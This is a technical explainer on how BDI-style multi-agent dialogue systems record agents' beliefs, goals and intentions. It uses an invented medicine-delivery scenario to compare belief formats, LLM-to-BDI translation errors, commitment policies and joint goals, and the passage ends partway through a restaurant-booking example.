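# How multi-agent dialogue systems record agents' beliefs and goals, and what the records make inspectable

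## What beliefs, goals and intentions are in a dialogue between software agents

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions within limits its designers set. In a multi-agent dialogue system, two or more agents, sometimes joined by people, exchange messages over several turns to reach or contest a result. An agent's messages depend on what it takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers call an agent's stance on what is true an informational attitude, of which belief is the usual example. They call its stance on what to bring about a motivational attitude, which can be a desire, goal or intention.

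An invented example helps distinguish beliefs, goals and intentions. Three agents have to get a box of medicine to a clinic by noon. The depot agent holds the stock, the transport agent runs the vans, and the clinic agent places the order. Two roads lead to the clinic, and a van can arrive in time by either. The short road crosses the north bridge and costs the transport agent 90 euros, while the southern road costs 160. The transport agent's owner has capped the cost of the job at 150 euros, and the other two agents do not know about the cap. The agents also disagree about whether the bridge is open. The depot agent has a road notice from the previous evening saying that it is closed, but the clinic agent has heard from a nurse who drove across it at eight this morning.

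The clinic agent's belief that the bridge is open is an informational attitude, and its goal of having the medicine by noon is a motivational one. The transport agent has an intention if it decides to send a van over the north bridge and keeps to that decision until a stated condition releases it. The depot agent and the clinic agent disagree about the bridge, so one of them must be wrong. The term "belief" allows for this. Rao and Georgeff (1995) use it instead of "knowledge" in *BDI Agents* because the stored information need only describe the likely state of the world. They also let an agent's desires conflict. For example, an air traffic system may have orders to land two aircraft a minute apart and to maximize runway use, and it may be unable to do both.

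### Why an intention is more than a strong desire

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman rejects the view that intention adds nothing to belief and desire, which he calls a "glue theory". On that view, a person's intention in raising an arm to hail a cab is just wanting a cab and believing that raising an arm will bring one. Bratman starts from intentions about the future and gives two reasons why people form them instead of deciding everything when the time comes. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so people need to do some of it in advance. They also have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves.

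Bratman's example is a plan to fly home on Sunday evening. Having made the plan, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Together with his other plans, it rules out some options. He can't take an afternoon limousine, for example, because he has arranged to meet a friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab and a bus, and only then does he choose by his ordinary preferences about speed and cost. When the time comes, he will normally just go. Until then he will normally not reconsider the plan, because he couldn't coordinate anything around a plan that he reopened every few minutes.

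A desire does none of this by itself, however strong it is. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* quote another passage of Bratman's, in which his desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with his other desires, but once he intends to play, "the matter is settled". Bratman also points out in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) that people sometimes settle on one of several options that attract them equally. The strength of their desires cannot explain which option they are now pursuing, yet the choice guides what they do next.

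The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes philosophers who reject this account. Some still hope to reduce intention to desire plus a belief about means. Others regard Bratman's demands for consistency among plans as a myth, because they think there are only reasons for doing one thing or another. The entry also sets out a dilemma. If deciding to do something gives a person a new reason to do it, a foolish decision can help to justify carrying it out. If it gives no such reason, sticking to plans looks like a habit that is useful on average but sometimes irrational in a particular case.

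These objections matter less to a software designer than to a theory of human rationality. A stored item that persists and narrows later choices can be useful in a program even if human intentions reduce to something else. Bratman conjectures that designers of artificial planners might rely on long-run results more freely than he would allow in judging people.

Rao and Georgeff reach a similar conclusion from engineering. Suppose the wind changes while an air traffic system is carrying out a landing schedule. Classical decision theory requires the system to choose again from scratch, while a conventional program runs to the end. If the world changes about as fast as the system can compute, the new choice may be out of date before it is finished, and the program that keeps running may miss the objective. Rao and Georgeff therefore store the chosen course of action as a separate component and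 limit how often the system reconsiders it. In OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the scheduling agent kept its landing sequence when the wind changed, as long as the next aircraft could still meet its assigned time.

Rao and Georgeff claim that all three attitudes are necessary in settings like this one, but they are careful not to claim that three are enough, and the delivery case supports that caution. *Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) extends the scheme for conversational agents with a category of guidelines, which are constraints on how an agent may pursue its intentions. The transport agent's cap of 150 euros fits much better there than among beliefs or goals, since it doesn't describe the world and the agent isn't trying to achieve anything by it. A designer who stores only the three classic attitudes could easily leave out the cap, which decides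 the route.

### One turn of the cycle

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an early one. A filter checks whether each new option is compatible with the plans the agent has already adopted, and the agent deliberates only about the options that pass. An override lets sufficiently important problems or opportunities through anyway. Rao and Georgeff's version has a queue of incoming events, a data structure for each of the three attitudes, and a loop that runs over them. The loop runs as follows for the transport agent at nine o'clock, with belief updating shown as a separate step.

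1. Perceive. A message from the clinic agent joins the queue. It asks for delivery by noon and adds that the north bridge is open.
2. Update beliefs. The program stores "north bridge open". (Whether it should take the clinic agent's word for this is a separate matter.)
3. Weigh goals. The program generates the available options, which are the north road at 90 euros, the southern road at 160, and declining the job. The cap excludes the southern road. Serving the clinic counts for more than leaving the van idle.
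4. Commit. The program stores an intention to deliver by noon over the north bridge.
5. Act. It books a van and sends an acceptance to the other two agents. It then collects whatever events have arrived in the meantime, removes any goals and intentions that it has achieved or now considers impossible, and starts again.

Steps three and four each contain two kinds of reasoning. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) distinguish deliberation, which decides what state of affairs to achieve and produces intentions, from means-ends reasoning, which decides how to achieve it and produces plans. The agent deliberates about whether to take the delivery job, then uses means-ends reasoning to choose a road. If something goes wrong, it can give up that road and still intend to make the delivery.

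Suppose the transport agent is booking the van when the depot agent's message arrives with news that the bridge is closed. The message waits in the queue until the next turn. By then the transport agent has a stored belief that the message contradicts, an intention that depends on that belief, and a public promise to two other agents.

The stored intention also affects what the agent considers. If someone offers a second job for the same van at the same hour, the filter described by Bratman and colleagues would discard the offer without fully comparing the two jobs, unless the offer was urgent enough to trigger the override. An observer would find the reason for discarding the offer in the intention, not in any belief or desire about the second job.

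Rao and Georgeff concede that their loop in its pure form is an idealisation. It assumes that the agent holds every logical consequence of its beliefs, which would require proofs that are not computable. Working systems use simpler beliefs, such as plain facts about the present situation. The theory treats beliefs, desires and intentions as operators in a logic, but implemented BDI systems have tended to treat them as data structures. Rao (1996) gives the complexity of proof as the main reason.

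### Stored attitudes and language-model agents

Rao and Georgeff built beliefs, desires and intentions into their agents as identifiable components, although a designer can also describe a system in those terms without building anything that corresponds to them. They argue that these components are useful when a system has to communicate with people or other agents, and should make the system simpler to build, maintain and verify. When developers of an air combat simulation replaced FORTRAN rules for pilot reasoning with explicit plans, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. This is the designers' own report about one system. It shows that explicit plans were easier to edit than the old code, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider could have worked out why a simulated pilot made a particular move.

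In the simplest design, an LLM agent consists of a prompt with its instructions, a transcript of the conversation so far, and a large language model, which is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The model turns the prompt and transcript into a long series of internal numerical activations and then into the next message. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with older knowledge-based systems, which had one operation for telling the system a fact and another for asking it a question. Telling changed a stored statement that a developer could find and edit. A language model has no equivalent of this telling operation. If a user types in the name of a new chief executive of Google, the model can use the name during that session, but the network's weights don't change, so the next user gets no benefit. Retraining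 can change the weights, but it is expensive.

Suppose the transport agent is an LLM agent of this simple kind. Its transcript contains the clinic agent's statement that the bridge is open and the depot agent's statement that it is closed, and its prompt contains the cap on cost. It replies that it will deliver by noon over the north bridge. A reader can see both statements, but the transcript doesn't show which one the agent relied on. It may have relied on neither and chosen the north road because the southern one was too expensive.

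The transcript can also omit an agent's most important beliefs and intentions. Walker and colleagues illustrate their framework with a constructed example in which a patient telephones for test results. The assistant's stored beliefs include that the results show a serious condition, and its stored intention is to have the doctor explain. Under its guidelines, it may not deliver sensitive news unless a human is nearby or involved. When the patient asks whether it is serious, the assistant replies that the doctor will be able to explain and offers to talk if the patient feels anxious. Someone with only the transcript would see a routine appointment booking. The transport agent's private cap is likewise something the agent holds but does not disclose.

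A designer can still give an LLM agent a stored record. Bădică and colleagues describe agents with long-term memory outside the model, and hybrids such as ChatBDI, in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions inside a BDI structure. Whether a system built around a language model has such a record therefore depends on its design.

A belief here is a stored statement that an agent treats as true when it chooses what to do. This excludes log entries that a program writes but never consults. Walker and colleagues use the word more broadly, to cover both the text that a system retrieves and the parameters of its model. Their usage is convenient for comparing architectures, but nobody can inspect a set of parameters and read off a statement such as "the bridge is open".

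Whether language models believe anything is still disputed. Bădică and colleagues ask whether a model can genuinely believe or only simulates believing through pattern matching. They find it relatively clear that models have no beliefs in the human sense, and they leave the rest of the question to philosophers.

### Four questions for an inspector

An agent is inspectable when an outsider can find out which beliefs, goals and intentions it had, what changed them, and whether they affected what the agent did.

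1. What did the agent hold at a given moment?
2. What changed it?
3. Did it bear on what the agent did?
4. If someone corrects it, does behaviour follow?

Suppose the van reaches the north bridge at half past ten and finds a barrier. The clinic's manager wants to know what the transport agent believed about the bridge at nine, when it accepted the job. She can't find this in a database that keeps only the current value, because the entry may since have changed to "closed". She also wants to know where the nine o'clock belief came from. If the agent recorded that it came from the clinic agent's message, she can go back to the nurse. Without a record of the source, she can't tell whether the error came from a bad source or a bad inference.

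Whether an entry affected the agent's action is harder to establish, since even a true and well-sourced entry may have had no effect. If the agent had also stored "southern road slow", the manager might think it avoided the road for that reason, when the cap had already excluded it. To find out, she would need to know what the agent would have done if the entry had been different.

The question about correction concerns what the agent will do next, and Bratman's account of intention complicates it. Suppose that a dispatcher corrects the entry before the van leaves, but the agent still sends the van north. The agent may never have consulted the entry, or it may have consulted it and kept to its plan, since intentions serve to keep plans stable. Bratman's distinctions suggest how to choose a correction that separates these cases. News that makes a plan less attractive, such as heavy traffic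 on the bridge, may reasonably leave the plan in place, because reconsidering takes time and effort. But a rational agent must reconsider if it comes to believe that the plan cannot succeed. The dispatcher therefore learns more about whether the agent consults the entry by changing "open" to "closed" than by changing "clear" to "busy".

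## Choosing a form for the belief record and filling it from messages

The transport agent's designer must choose a form for the belief "north bridge open" before the first message arrives. That form determines which questions a program can answer from the stored belief and which parts of the clinic agent's message the record omits. Five forms are in common use.

| Form | The belief written in it |
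|---|---|
| Logical fact with its source | `open(north_bridge)[source(clinic)]` |
| Formula with a belief operator | `bel(transport, open(north_bridge))` |
| Slot in an information state | `north_bridge_status = open` |
| Probability | `P(open) = 0.9` |
| Sentence in the prompt | "The clinic says the north bridge is open. A nurse drove over it at eight." |

### What each form keeps and loses

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao introduced in 1996 for BDI agents, stores a belief as a predicate applied to named things, here "open" applied to the north bridge. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) extends the language so that each belief is also labelled with its source. The source can be another agent, the agent's own perception, or the agent itself when it writes itself a reminder. Jason, an open-source interpreter for AgentSpeak,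 adds this label to every belief automatically.

A plan can then require particular sources. Under Vieira and colleagues' rule, a query succeeds if a stored belief matches its predicate and has at least the sources listed in the query. In one of their examples, a plan requires two witnesses before the agent treats someone as a cheat. The transport agent's owner could likewise allow the north road only when the clinic and the depot both report the bridge open.

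Jason also has two kinds of negation. The condition `not open(north_bridge)` holds when the agent has no belief that the bridge is open, while `~open(north_bridge)` is a belief that it is closed. With only `not`, a program can't distinguish a closed bridge from one that nobody has mentioned. The slides for *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason* (Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge, 2007) use the difference in a plan for leaving home, in which an agent with no belief either way about whether it is raining sends a message to ask its mother.

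Jason manages the source note, but the format has no built-in place for time or certainty, so the programmer has to define and maintain any other notes. The source note would name the clinic agent but not the nurse. Nested notes could record that the clinic had the news from someone else, but Vieira and colleagues deliberately leave them out. A Jason agent can also store both `open(north_bridge)` and `~open(north_bridge)`, so it needs a separate rule for choosing between them.

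A belief operator names the believer inside the formula. The result is itself a statement, so it can go inside another operator, which is how logicians write beliefs about beliefs. Researchers have used this form to define what messages mean. In one definition, which Vieira and colleagues reproduce, a sender must believe what it tells another agent, and the receiver then knows that the sender believes it. The transport agent would therefore know what the clinic agent believes about the bridge, but could keep its own belief.

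A program can in principle derive consequences from such formulas, though Rao complained about how much computation this takes. Vieira and colleagues object that nobody can check the formulas against arbitrary software. Suppose the depot agent is an old stock-control program with a messaging layer on top. Nothing defines when such a program believes that a bridge is closed, so nobody can prove that its messages satisfy the formulas. Vieira and colleagues avoid this problem by defining belief in terms of the contents of an AgentSpeak agent's belief base, and they accept that their solution covers only that language. The belief operator seems more useful for specifying what a record should mean than for keeping one.

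The information-state approach comes from research on dialogue systems. An information state holds what earlier moves in a conversation have added and what motivates the next one. Haghshenas, in *The Information State Update (ISU)*, lists five parts of such a theory. For the delivery they would be:

- the pieces of information, such as the bridge's status and the deadline
- a formal representation for each, such as a slot or a list
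- the dialogue moves, such as asking and answering
- update rules, for example that an answer fills the matching slot
- a strategy for deciding which rule to apply when several could apply.

Larsson's *Static and dynamic information state* separates what can change during a dialogue from what stays fixed. The rules for interpreting utterances are normally fixed, and so is a road database unless a message can alter it. To learn why a slot is set to "open", an inspector therefore needs the rules as well as the slot.

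This form is good at tracking where a conversation has got to. An experimental system that Larsson describes draws on the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's theory of questions under discussion, and its state includes unresolved questions. If the transport agent has just asked whether the north bridge is open, "yes" is enough to fill the slot. If the clinic agent says "by noon" before anyone has asked about a deadline, the system can silently add the question and treat the words as its answer, which Larsson calls accommodation. But a plain slot keeps only the latest value and no source, so the designer has to add a history and a source note.

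A probability can express how sure the agent is, and a program can update it by arithmetic. Suppose the transport agent starts at 0.5 that the bridge is open, and the clinic agent reports open bridges as open nine times in ten and closed bridges as open one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, the clinic agent's message that the bridge is open raises the probability to 0.9. Then the depot agent passes on its notice. Suppose a notice like this exists for eight in ten closed bridges and, because notices go out of date, for three in ten open ones. If the two reports are independent, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × 0.3/0.8, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 0.77. The calculation needs error rates that the designer may have to guess. The result also doesn't show what evidence produced it, since a value of 0.5 can mean that the agent has heard nothing or has heard two equally good reports that conflict.

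A sentence in the prompt can keep the nurse, the time and any hedge. Ordinary code can search it for words but can't reliably tell what follows from it, because natural language is unstructured and prone to ambiguity (Ichida, 2024). NatBDI, a system that Bădică and colleagues describe, also writes its plans in ordinary language and uses a second language model to judge whether the agent's beliefs entail a plan's conditions. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, report that with 13 hand-written plans, NatBDI performed substantially better than with trial-and-error learning alone. They also explain that beliefs that exist only in a prompt are fragile because the model has no separate store to consult and must infer its beliefs from the text again at each turn.

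If someone will have to inspect the dialogue, the annotated fact is the best starting point, because a program can test it and a reader can see where it came from. Jason lets programmers add other annotations, so one could hold the original sentence. The agent would act on the fact, and the clinic's manager could compare it with that sentence.

### Two meanings of "belief state"

In research on spoken dialogue, a "belief state" is a probability distribution over what the user wants. Suppose a nurse phones an automated booking line on a bad connection. The system's belief state might give 0.7 to delivery by noon, 0.2 to delivery by one o'clock and 0.1 to cancelling an order. The system can use these probabilities to decide whether to ask her to repeat herself. The distribution covers her request and need not include anything about the bridge.

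Researchers who build BDI agents also use "belief state" for the agent's stored facts. *SPA* (Best, Narang and Manocha, 2020) describes virtual characters that question one another to fill gaps in their plans. A character's belief state is the set of facts it takes to be true or false, and any missing fact counts as unknown. In the paper's example, a character knows which key opens one safe but has no information about the key to another. Reported accuracy in tracking the belief state may refer to either meaning, so the reader has to check which.

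### How ChatBDI turns a sentence into a belief

*ChatBDI* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) connects people who type ordinary sentences to agents written in Jason. Its language model has a narrower role than the survey by Bădică and colleagues suggests. It only translates, while the BDI program still updates the beliefs and chooses the intentions. The clinic's manager might, for example, type "The north bridge is open now" to the transport agent.

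1. Before the conversation, an interpreter agent sends the transport agent some extra plans. These let it report its vocabulary and reply when it can't process a message. Its source code doesn't change.
2. The interpreter asks for the vocabulary, which comes from the agent's current beliefs and from the triggers and conditions of its plans. It might include `open(Road)` and `deliver(Item, Place, Time)`.
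3. An embedding model converts the manager's sentence and each vocabulary item into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. The interpreter picks the nearest item, `open(Road)`. If nothing is close enough, it tells the manager that it hasn't understood and stops.
4. A language model classifies the sentence as informing, asking or requesting an action.
5. The language model takes the sentence and the chosen item and writes `open(north_bridge)`.
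6. The interpreter sends this in KQML, a message format that labels each message with its purpose. The transport agent handles it like a message from any other agent and stores `open(north_bridge)[source(manager)]`.
7. The BDI program decides what to do. If it replies, the language model turns the reply into a sentence.

Gatti (2026), in *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps*, still uses this pipeline, now for agents in three-dimensional virtual worlds.

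A mistake in steps three to five happens before the belief reaches the store. The agent then reasons correctly from something nobody said, and the record correctly shows what the agent believed. Gatti and colleagues warn that translations may be wrong and that the system needs safeguards.

In *Let Me Talk to You!*, Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando measured how often the translation works. They wrote 229 sentences in ten domains, including banking, cooking and car control, and paired each with the correct purpose and content. Averaged over many models and settings, the system found the right vocabulary item 82.9% of the time, the right purpose 63.6% of the time, and exactly the right content 25.2% of the time. It got both purpose and content right 17.5% of the time. The best model for purpose exceeded 90%, and the best for content reached 45%.

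The low figure for content counts a misplaced quotation mark or capital letter as a failure, and simple clean-up code could repair many of those, so it doesn't mean that three beliefs in four would be false. Other features of the test make it too lenient. The scoring masks numbers, so a cap of 510 euros might pass for one of 150. The models also received vocabulary items with the correct predicate when they wrote the content, so failures to find the right item would add to the error rate. The test covered statements and questions but no requests for action. Gatti and colleagues ran everything on a laptop with fairly small models, and a larger model might do considerably better.

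### Letting the model choose the names

In ChatBDI, the agent's existing code limits what the translator can write. Lawton and colleagues restrict their language model less. Before their agent answers a user's question, the model extracts two kinds of belief. Schema beliefs describe the type of task, such as "task requires computing a ratio", and help the system find a plan to reuse. Ground beliefs are entries with a name, a value, a unit and a source. Ordinary code can then check whether an entry with a given name exists, without calling the model again. For the transport agent, such a check could confirm that `bridge_status` has a value, but not that the value is correct.

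Their own illustration shows a problem with letting a model choose the names. The question is how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon at his marathon pace. Two of the three ground beliefs are named `target_entity`, one for the distance and one for the speed, so a program can't tell them apart by name. The source recorded for both is the user, who supplied neither number.

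Using an eight-billion-parameter model, the agent attempted 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. It answered 9.4% correctly in a single pass and 13.2% when it could try over several rounds. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable web search and poor use of tools. The scores are for final answers, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the extracted beliefs.

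### How translations go wrong

The error most likely to send the van to a barrier is wrong polarity, as when the depot agent writes "the north bridge is no longer open" and the translator stores `open(north_bridge)`. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, make a related point about speech recognition: losing the word "not" may completely change a sentence's meaning but counts as only one wrong word. ChatBDI's search for the nearest vocabulary item offers little protection, because `open(Road)` is the right item for both the sentence and its opposite. A subtler error is to record ignorance as denial, for example by storing "I can't confirm that the bridge is open" as `~open(north_bridge)`.

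Translators can also drop the sender's uncertainty. "A nurse got across at eight, so it's probably still open" becomes `open(north_bridge)[source(clinic)]`, the same record that a flat assertion from the clinic agent would have produced. The transport agent then has no reason to check the bridge again before the van leaves.

A template with too many fields can lead the model to invent facts. If the template for a delivery request has a route field, the model may fill in the north road when the clinic agent asked only for delivery by noon. Misreading the purpose of a message can also put invented facts in the record. Gatti and colleagues found that many classification errors involved questions phrased as statements or commands. For example, a translator that takes "Tell me whether the north bridge is open" for a statement will store a belief that nobody asserted.

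Sometimes the agent's vocabulary can't express what a message says. Suppose the message says the bridge is open only to vehicles under 3.5 tonnes, but the vocabulary has no term for weight. The translator can store `open(north_bridge)`, in which case the agent might send a heavy van, or it can reject the message and leave the agent without useful information. In ChatBDI, a stricter threshold in step three produces more rejections, while a looser one lets through more beliefs that only roughly fit the message.

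### Measuring the errors on a labelled sample

A designer can estimate these errors before relying on the record.

1. Draw a random sample of messages from real dialogues. Add a separate set that is rich in negations, hedges, indirect questions and unfamiliar concepts, since a random sample may contain few of them. Report the two sets separately.
2. Have two people write the correct entry for each message without seeing the system's output. They need labels for "nothing to store" and "the format can't express this". Where they disagree, they should settle the case by a written rule or mark the message as ambiguous.
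3. Run the translator with the settings it will have in use. Repeat each message several times if the output varies, but count messages when working out the uncertainty. The 3,435 tests of vocabulary matching by Gatti and colleagues are exactly fifteen times their 229 sentences, and repeated runs tell a designer little about sentences outside the set.
4. Score purpose, predicate, names, numbers, polarity, hedge and source separately. Ignore harmless differences in capitals and quotation marks, but don't mask numbers.
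5. Count missing beliefs as well as wrong ones. If the messages contain 160 facts and the system stores 150 entries, of which 120 are correct, then 80% of its entries are right and it has captured 75% of the facts.
6. Give the agent the correct entries and then the translated ones, and compare the plans it chooses.

The label for what the format can't express separates limits of the format from translation errors, which have different remedies. If the record has no place for "probably", the designer has to change the format, because even a better translator couldn't preserve the hedge. Estimating the rate of rare errors takes a larger sample than people tend to expect. Six reversed polarities among 150 entries is a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, assuming the entries are independent.

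## Recording goals and intentions, and deciding when to drop them

Even if every belief in the transport agent's record is correct, the record may not show what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the agent asks the clinic agent whether the north bridge is open. It may want to send the medicine that way, or it may hope the bridge is closed so that it can justify asking its owner for more than 150 euros. Its beliefs about the bridge, the prices and the deadline could be the same in both cases. *System and Method for Cooperative Plan-Based Utterance-Guided Multimodal Dialogue* (2022), a patent application for a dialogue system that plans what to say, includes a rule for this ambiguity. When a user wants to know whether something is true, the system infers only that the user may want it to be true or may want it to be false.

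Beliefs about the future can't replace a record of goals either, because they don't show which of the expected results the agent is pursuing. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, give the example of a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. The transport agent likewise expects the northern trip to deliver the medicine and to cost 90 euros. If the medicine doesn't arrive, the agent has a reason to try again, but if the trip turns out to be free, it has no reason to find another way to spend the money.

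### Desires, goals, intentions and plan steps

Rao and Georgeff define goals as chosen desires that are consistent with one another and that the agent believes it can achieve. An intention adds a commitment to pursue the goal. A plan step is one action that serves an intention.

| Entry | Example for the transport agent | When the agent removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Serve the clinic; have the van serviced this morning | Its preferences change |
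| Adopted goal | Medicine at the clinic by noon | It chooses differently or stops believing that it can succeed |
| Intention | Deliver by noon; cross the north bridge to do so | A release condition holds |
| Plan step | Book the van for ten o'clock | It has done the step, or has dropped the intention behind it |

Many systems merge some of these entries. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe intentions as desires that an agent has adopted for active pursuit, which in practice usually means that it has selected a plan. That saves storage, but an agent that stores only the selected plan can lose track of its purpose when the plan fails. The transport agent's designer can avoid this by giving the delivery and the route separate entries and linking them:

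`intend(deliver(medicine, clinic, noon))[because(clinic_order)]`

`intend(cross(north_bridge))[for(deliver(medicine, clinic, noon))]`

An agent can record its goal and its intended route as separate entries. If a bridge on the route closes, the agent can delete the route and keep the goal, which a new route still has to achieve.

### Persistent goals

An agent that could drop a goal whenever it liked would be useless to the others as a basis for planning. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, therefore define a persistent goal by what has to happen before the agent gives it up:

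`P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))`

Here x is the agent and p is what it wants to be true. `LATER p` means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and `□¬p` means that p will never be true. The formula means that the agent has the goal that p come true later, believes that p is false now, and won't give up the goal before it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

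This agent would keep trying to deliver the medicine even after the clinic had cancelled the order, because delivery would still be possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a goal relative to a further condition, q, which the agent may drop if it believes q is false, written `BEL(x, ¬q)`. For the delivery, q could be "the clinic still needs the medicine".

They then define intending an action as having a persistent goal to have done the action after believing, just beforehand, that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. A driver who takes a wrong turn and ends up across the bridge hasn't carried out an intention to cross it.

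In the patent application, the record of each persistent goal or intention can include a field for q, the state of affairs on which it depends. The system can drop the entry if it comes to believe that q no longer holds. When the system believes an action is impossible, it also retracts any beliefs and goals that depended solely on that action. Recording these dependencies makes it easier to trace why an entry disappeared, provided the old entry is preserved. The system removes achieved goals from its database, so someone reading it later would also need a log.

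### Three policies and a closed bridge

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude instead of defining it from goals, which lets them vary the conditions for giving it up. They describe three policies. In their notation, simplified here, `A` means "in every possible future", `E` means "in at least one possible future" and `◇φ` means that φ is true at some point. All three policies have the same form:

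`INTEND(A◇φ) → A(INTEND(A◇φ) UNTIL release)`

| Policy | Release condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | `BEL(φ)` | The agent believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | `BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ)` | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can |
| Open-minded | `BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(E◇φ)` | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Suppose that at five past nine the transport agent comes to believe the north bridge will stay closed all day. Under the blind policy, it still intends to cross because it doesn't believe it has crossed yet. It sends the van to the barrier, and the policy has no rule for turning the van back.

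Under the single-minded policy, the agent drops the intention to cross. Whether it also drops the intention to deliver depends on how the designer recorded the cap of 150 euros. If the cap is an absolute limit, the agent has no permitted route left and gives up the delivery. If the owner can raise the cap, delivery by the southern road is still possible, so the agent keeps the intention to deliver and asks for another ten euros.

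The open-minded agent reacts to the closure in the same way because, under another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. When it stops believing that it can cross, it loses the goal and, under its policy, then drops the intention. The two agents can behave differently when the clinic finds a spare box in its storeroom. Delivery is still possible, so the single-minded agent keeps driving, while the open-minded one can stop as soon as it removes the goal.

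Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixed policy, open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. This seems to suit the transport agent, which should stop when nobody needs the medicine but shouldn't reconsider its road just because another has become slightly more attractive.

They say that Cohen and Levesque's stubborn agent corresponds to a single-minded one whose beliefs are always true. But Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that success is impossible before it gives up, whereas a single-minded agent need only stop believing that success is possible. If the clinic and the depot disagree about the bridge and the transport agent suspends judgement, it can drop the intention if it is single-minded, but must keep it under Cohen and Levesque's definition. A designer who writes "drop when impossible" in a specification has to decide which of the two conditions applies.

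Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded, but their proof assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever, so the result gives limited assurance about performance. The transport agent could be blindly committed and satisfy this assumption only if it got across or came to believe falsely that it had. A working program needs a deadline or some other way to drop an intention.

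### How often to reconsider

A release condition has no effect until the agent checks it, and checking takes time. In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points by dealing with them before they disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The experimenters varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, then compared the points each agent earned with the points available.

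Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time deliberating, which rarely changed their plans. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed sooner that a target had gone or a better one had appeared.

Suppose it takes the transport agent two minutes to check the bridge, and a wasted trip to the barrier takes forty. If there is a 2% chance that the bridge has closed since the last check, another check saves 0.8 minutes on average, which is less than the two minutes it takes. If the chance is 10%, it saves four minutes on average. The break-even point is a 5% chance. The agent should record when it last reconsidered, so that the clinic's manager can see whether it considered the news.

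### Goals that several agents share

The policies so far allow the transport agent to give up the delivery without telling anyone. The clinic would then wait until noon for a van that had never left. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) deal with this in *On Acting Together* by defining a joint persistent goal. For the delivery, it requires that:

- the three agents mutually believe that the medicine has not arrived
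- they mutually believe that they all want it to arrive
- each keeps at least a weak form of the goal until they mutually believe that the medicine has arrived, that it can't arrive, or that the reason for sending it has gone.

An agent has the weak form if it is still pursuing the delivery, or if it has privately concluded that the delivery is finished, impossible or pointless and has the goal of making this mutually believed. The transport agent may therefore stop trying to drive to the clinic when it finds that it can't get there, but it then has the goal of telling the others. The clinic agent takes on the same goal if it finds the spare box, as does whichever agent first learns that the delivery has succeeded. A record can include this goal as an ordinary entry, such as `inform(clinic, cannot_deliver)`, which stays until the clinic agent acknowledges the message. The acknowledgement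 is a practical substitute for mutual belief, which strictly requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. The transport agent can inform the others without revealing its cap.

*Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives more attention to how the work is divided. In its SharedPlans model, a group's plan consists of individual intentions and mutual beliefs, with no separate joint intention. The depot agent intends to pack the box, and the transport agent intends to drive it. Each also intends that the other succeed, so the depot agent has a reason to pass on a closure notice even though driving isn't its job. A SharedPlan can be partial, so the agents can agree on the delivery before anyone has chosen a road. The agents communicate because of these intentions and the need to complete the plan, whereas Levesque and colleagues make the duty to inform the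 other agents part of the commitment itself.

The joint persistent goal is a better starting point for a designer who is most worried about agents withdrawing silently, while SharedPlans are more useful for finding a task that nobody has taken on. With either one, the agents may need to discuss a plan that one of them thinks is wrong. *Collaborating on Referring Expressions* models how two speakers agree on a description of an object, and it keeps the current plan in the common ground even when the plan may be invalid. Each agent has a belief about whether the plan works and intends to make that belief mutual. For the delivery, the shared record would keep both the northern route and the depot agent's objection to it while the agents look for a replacement.

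### A dialogue system that can explain its questions

In *Eva*, Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe a working system that uses this theory in conversation. Eva infers what the user intends, looks for obstacles, finds plans to overcome them and plans its own utterances along with its other actions, all without a script. In *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems*, Cohen, Galescu and Shvo (2025) describe the approach as using a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the other participant believes and wants.

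The patent application describes another plan-based system in enough detail to follow a single question. A user asks for a table at a restaurant called Vittorio on Friday.

1. The system infers that the user wants it to make the reservation, and adopts that goal.
2. A reservation needs a time. A planning rule says that an agent must know the required details of an action before performing it, so the system acquires the goal of knowing what time the user wants.
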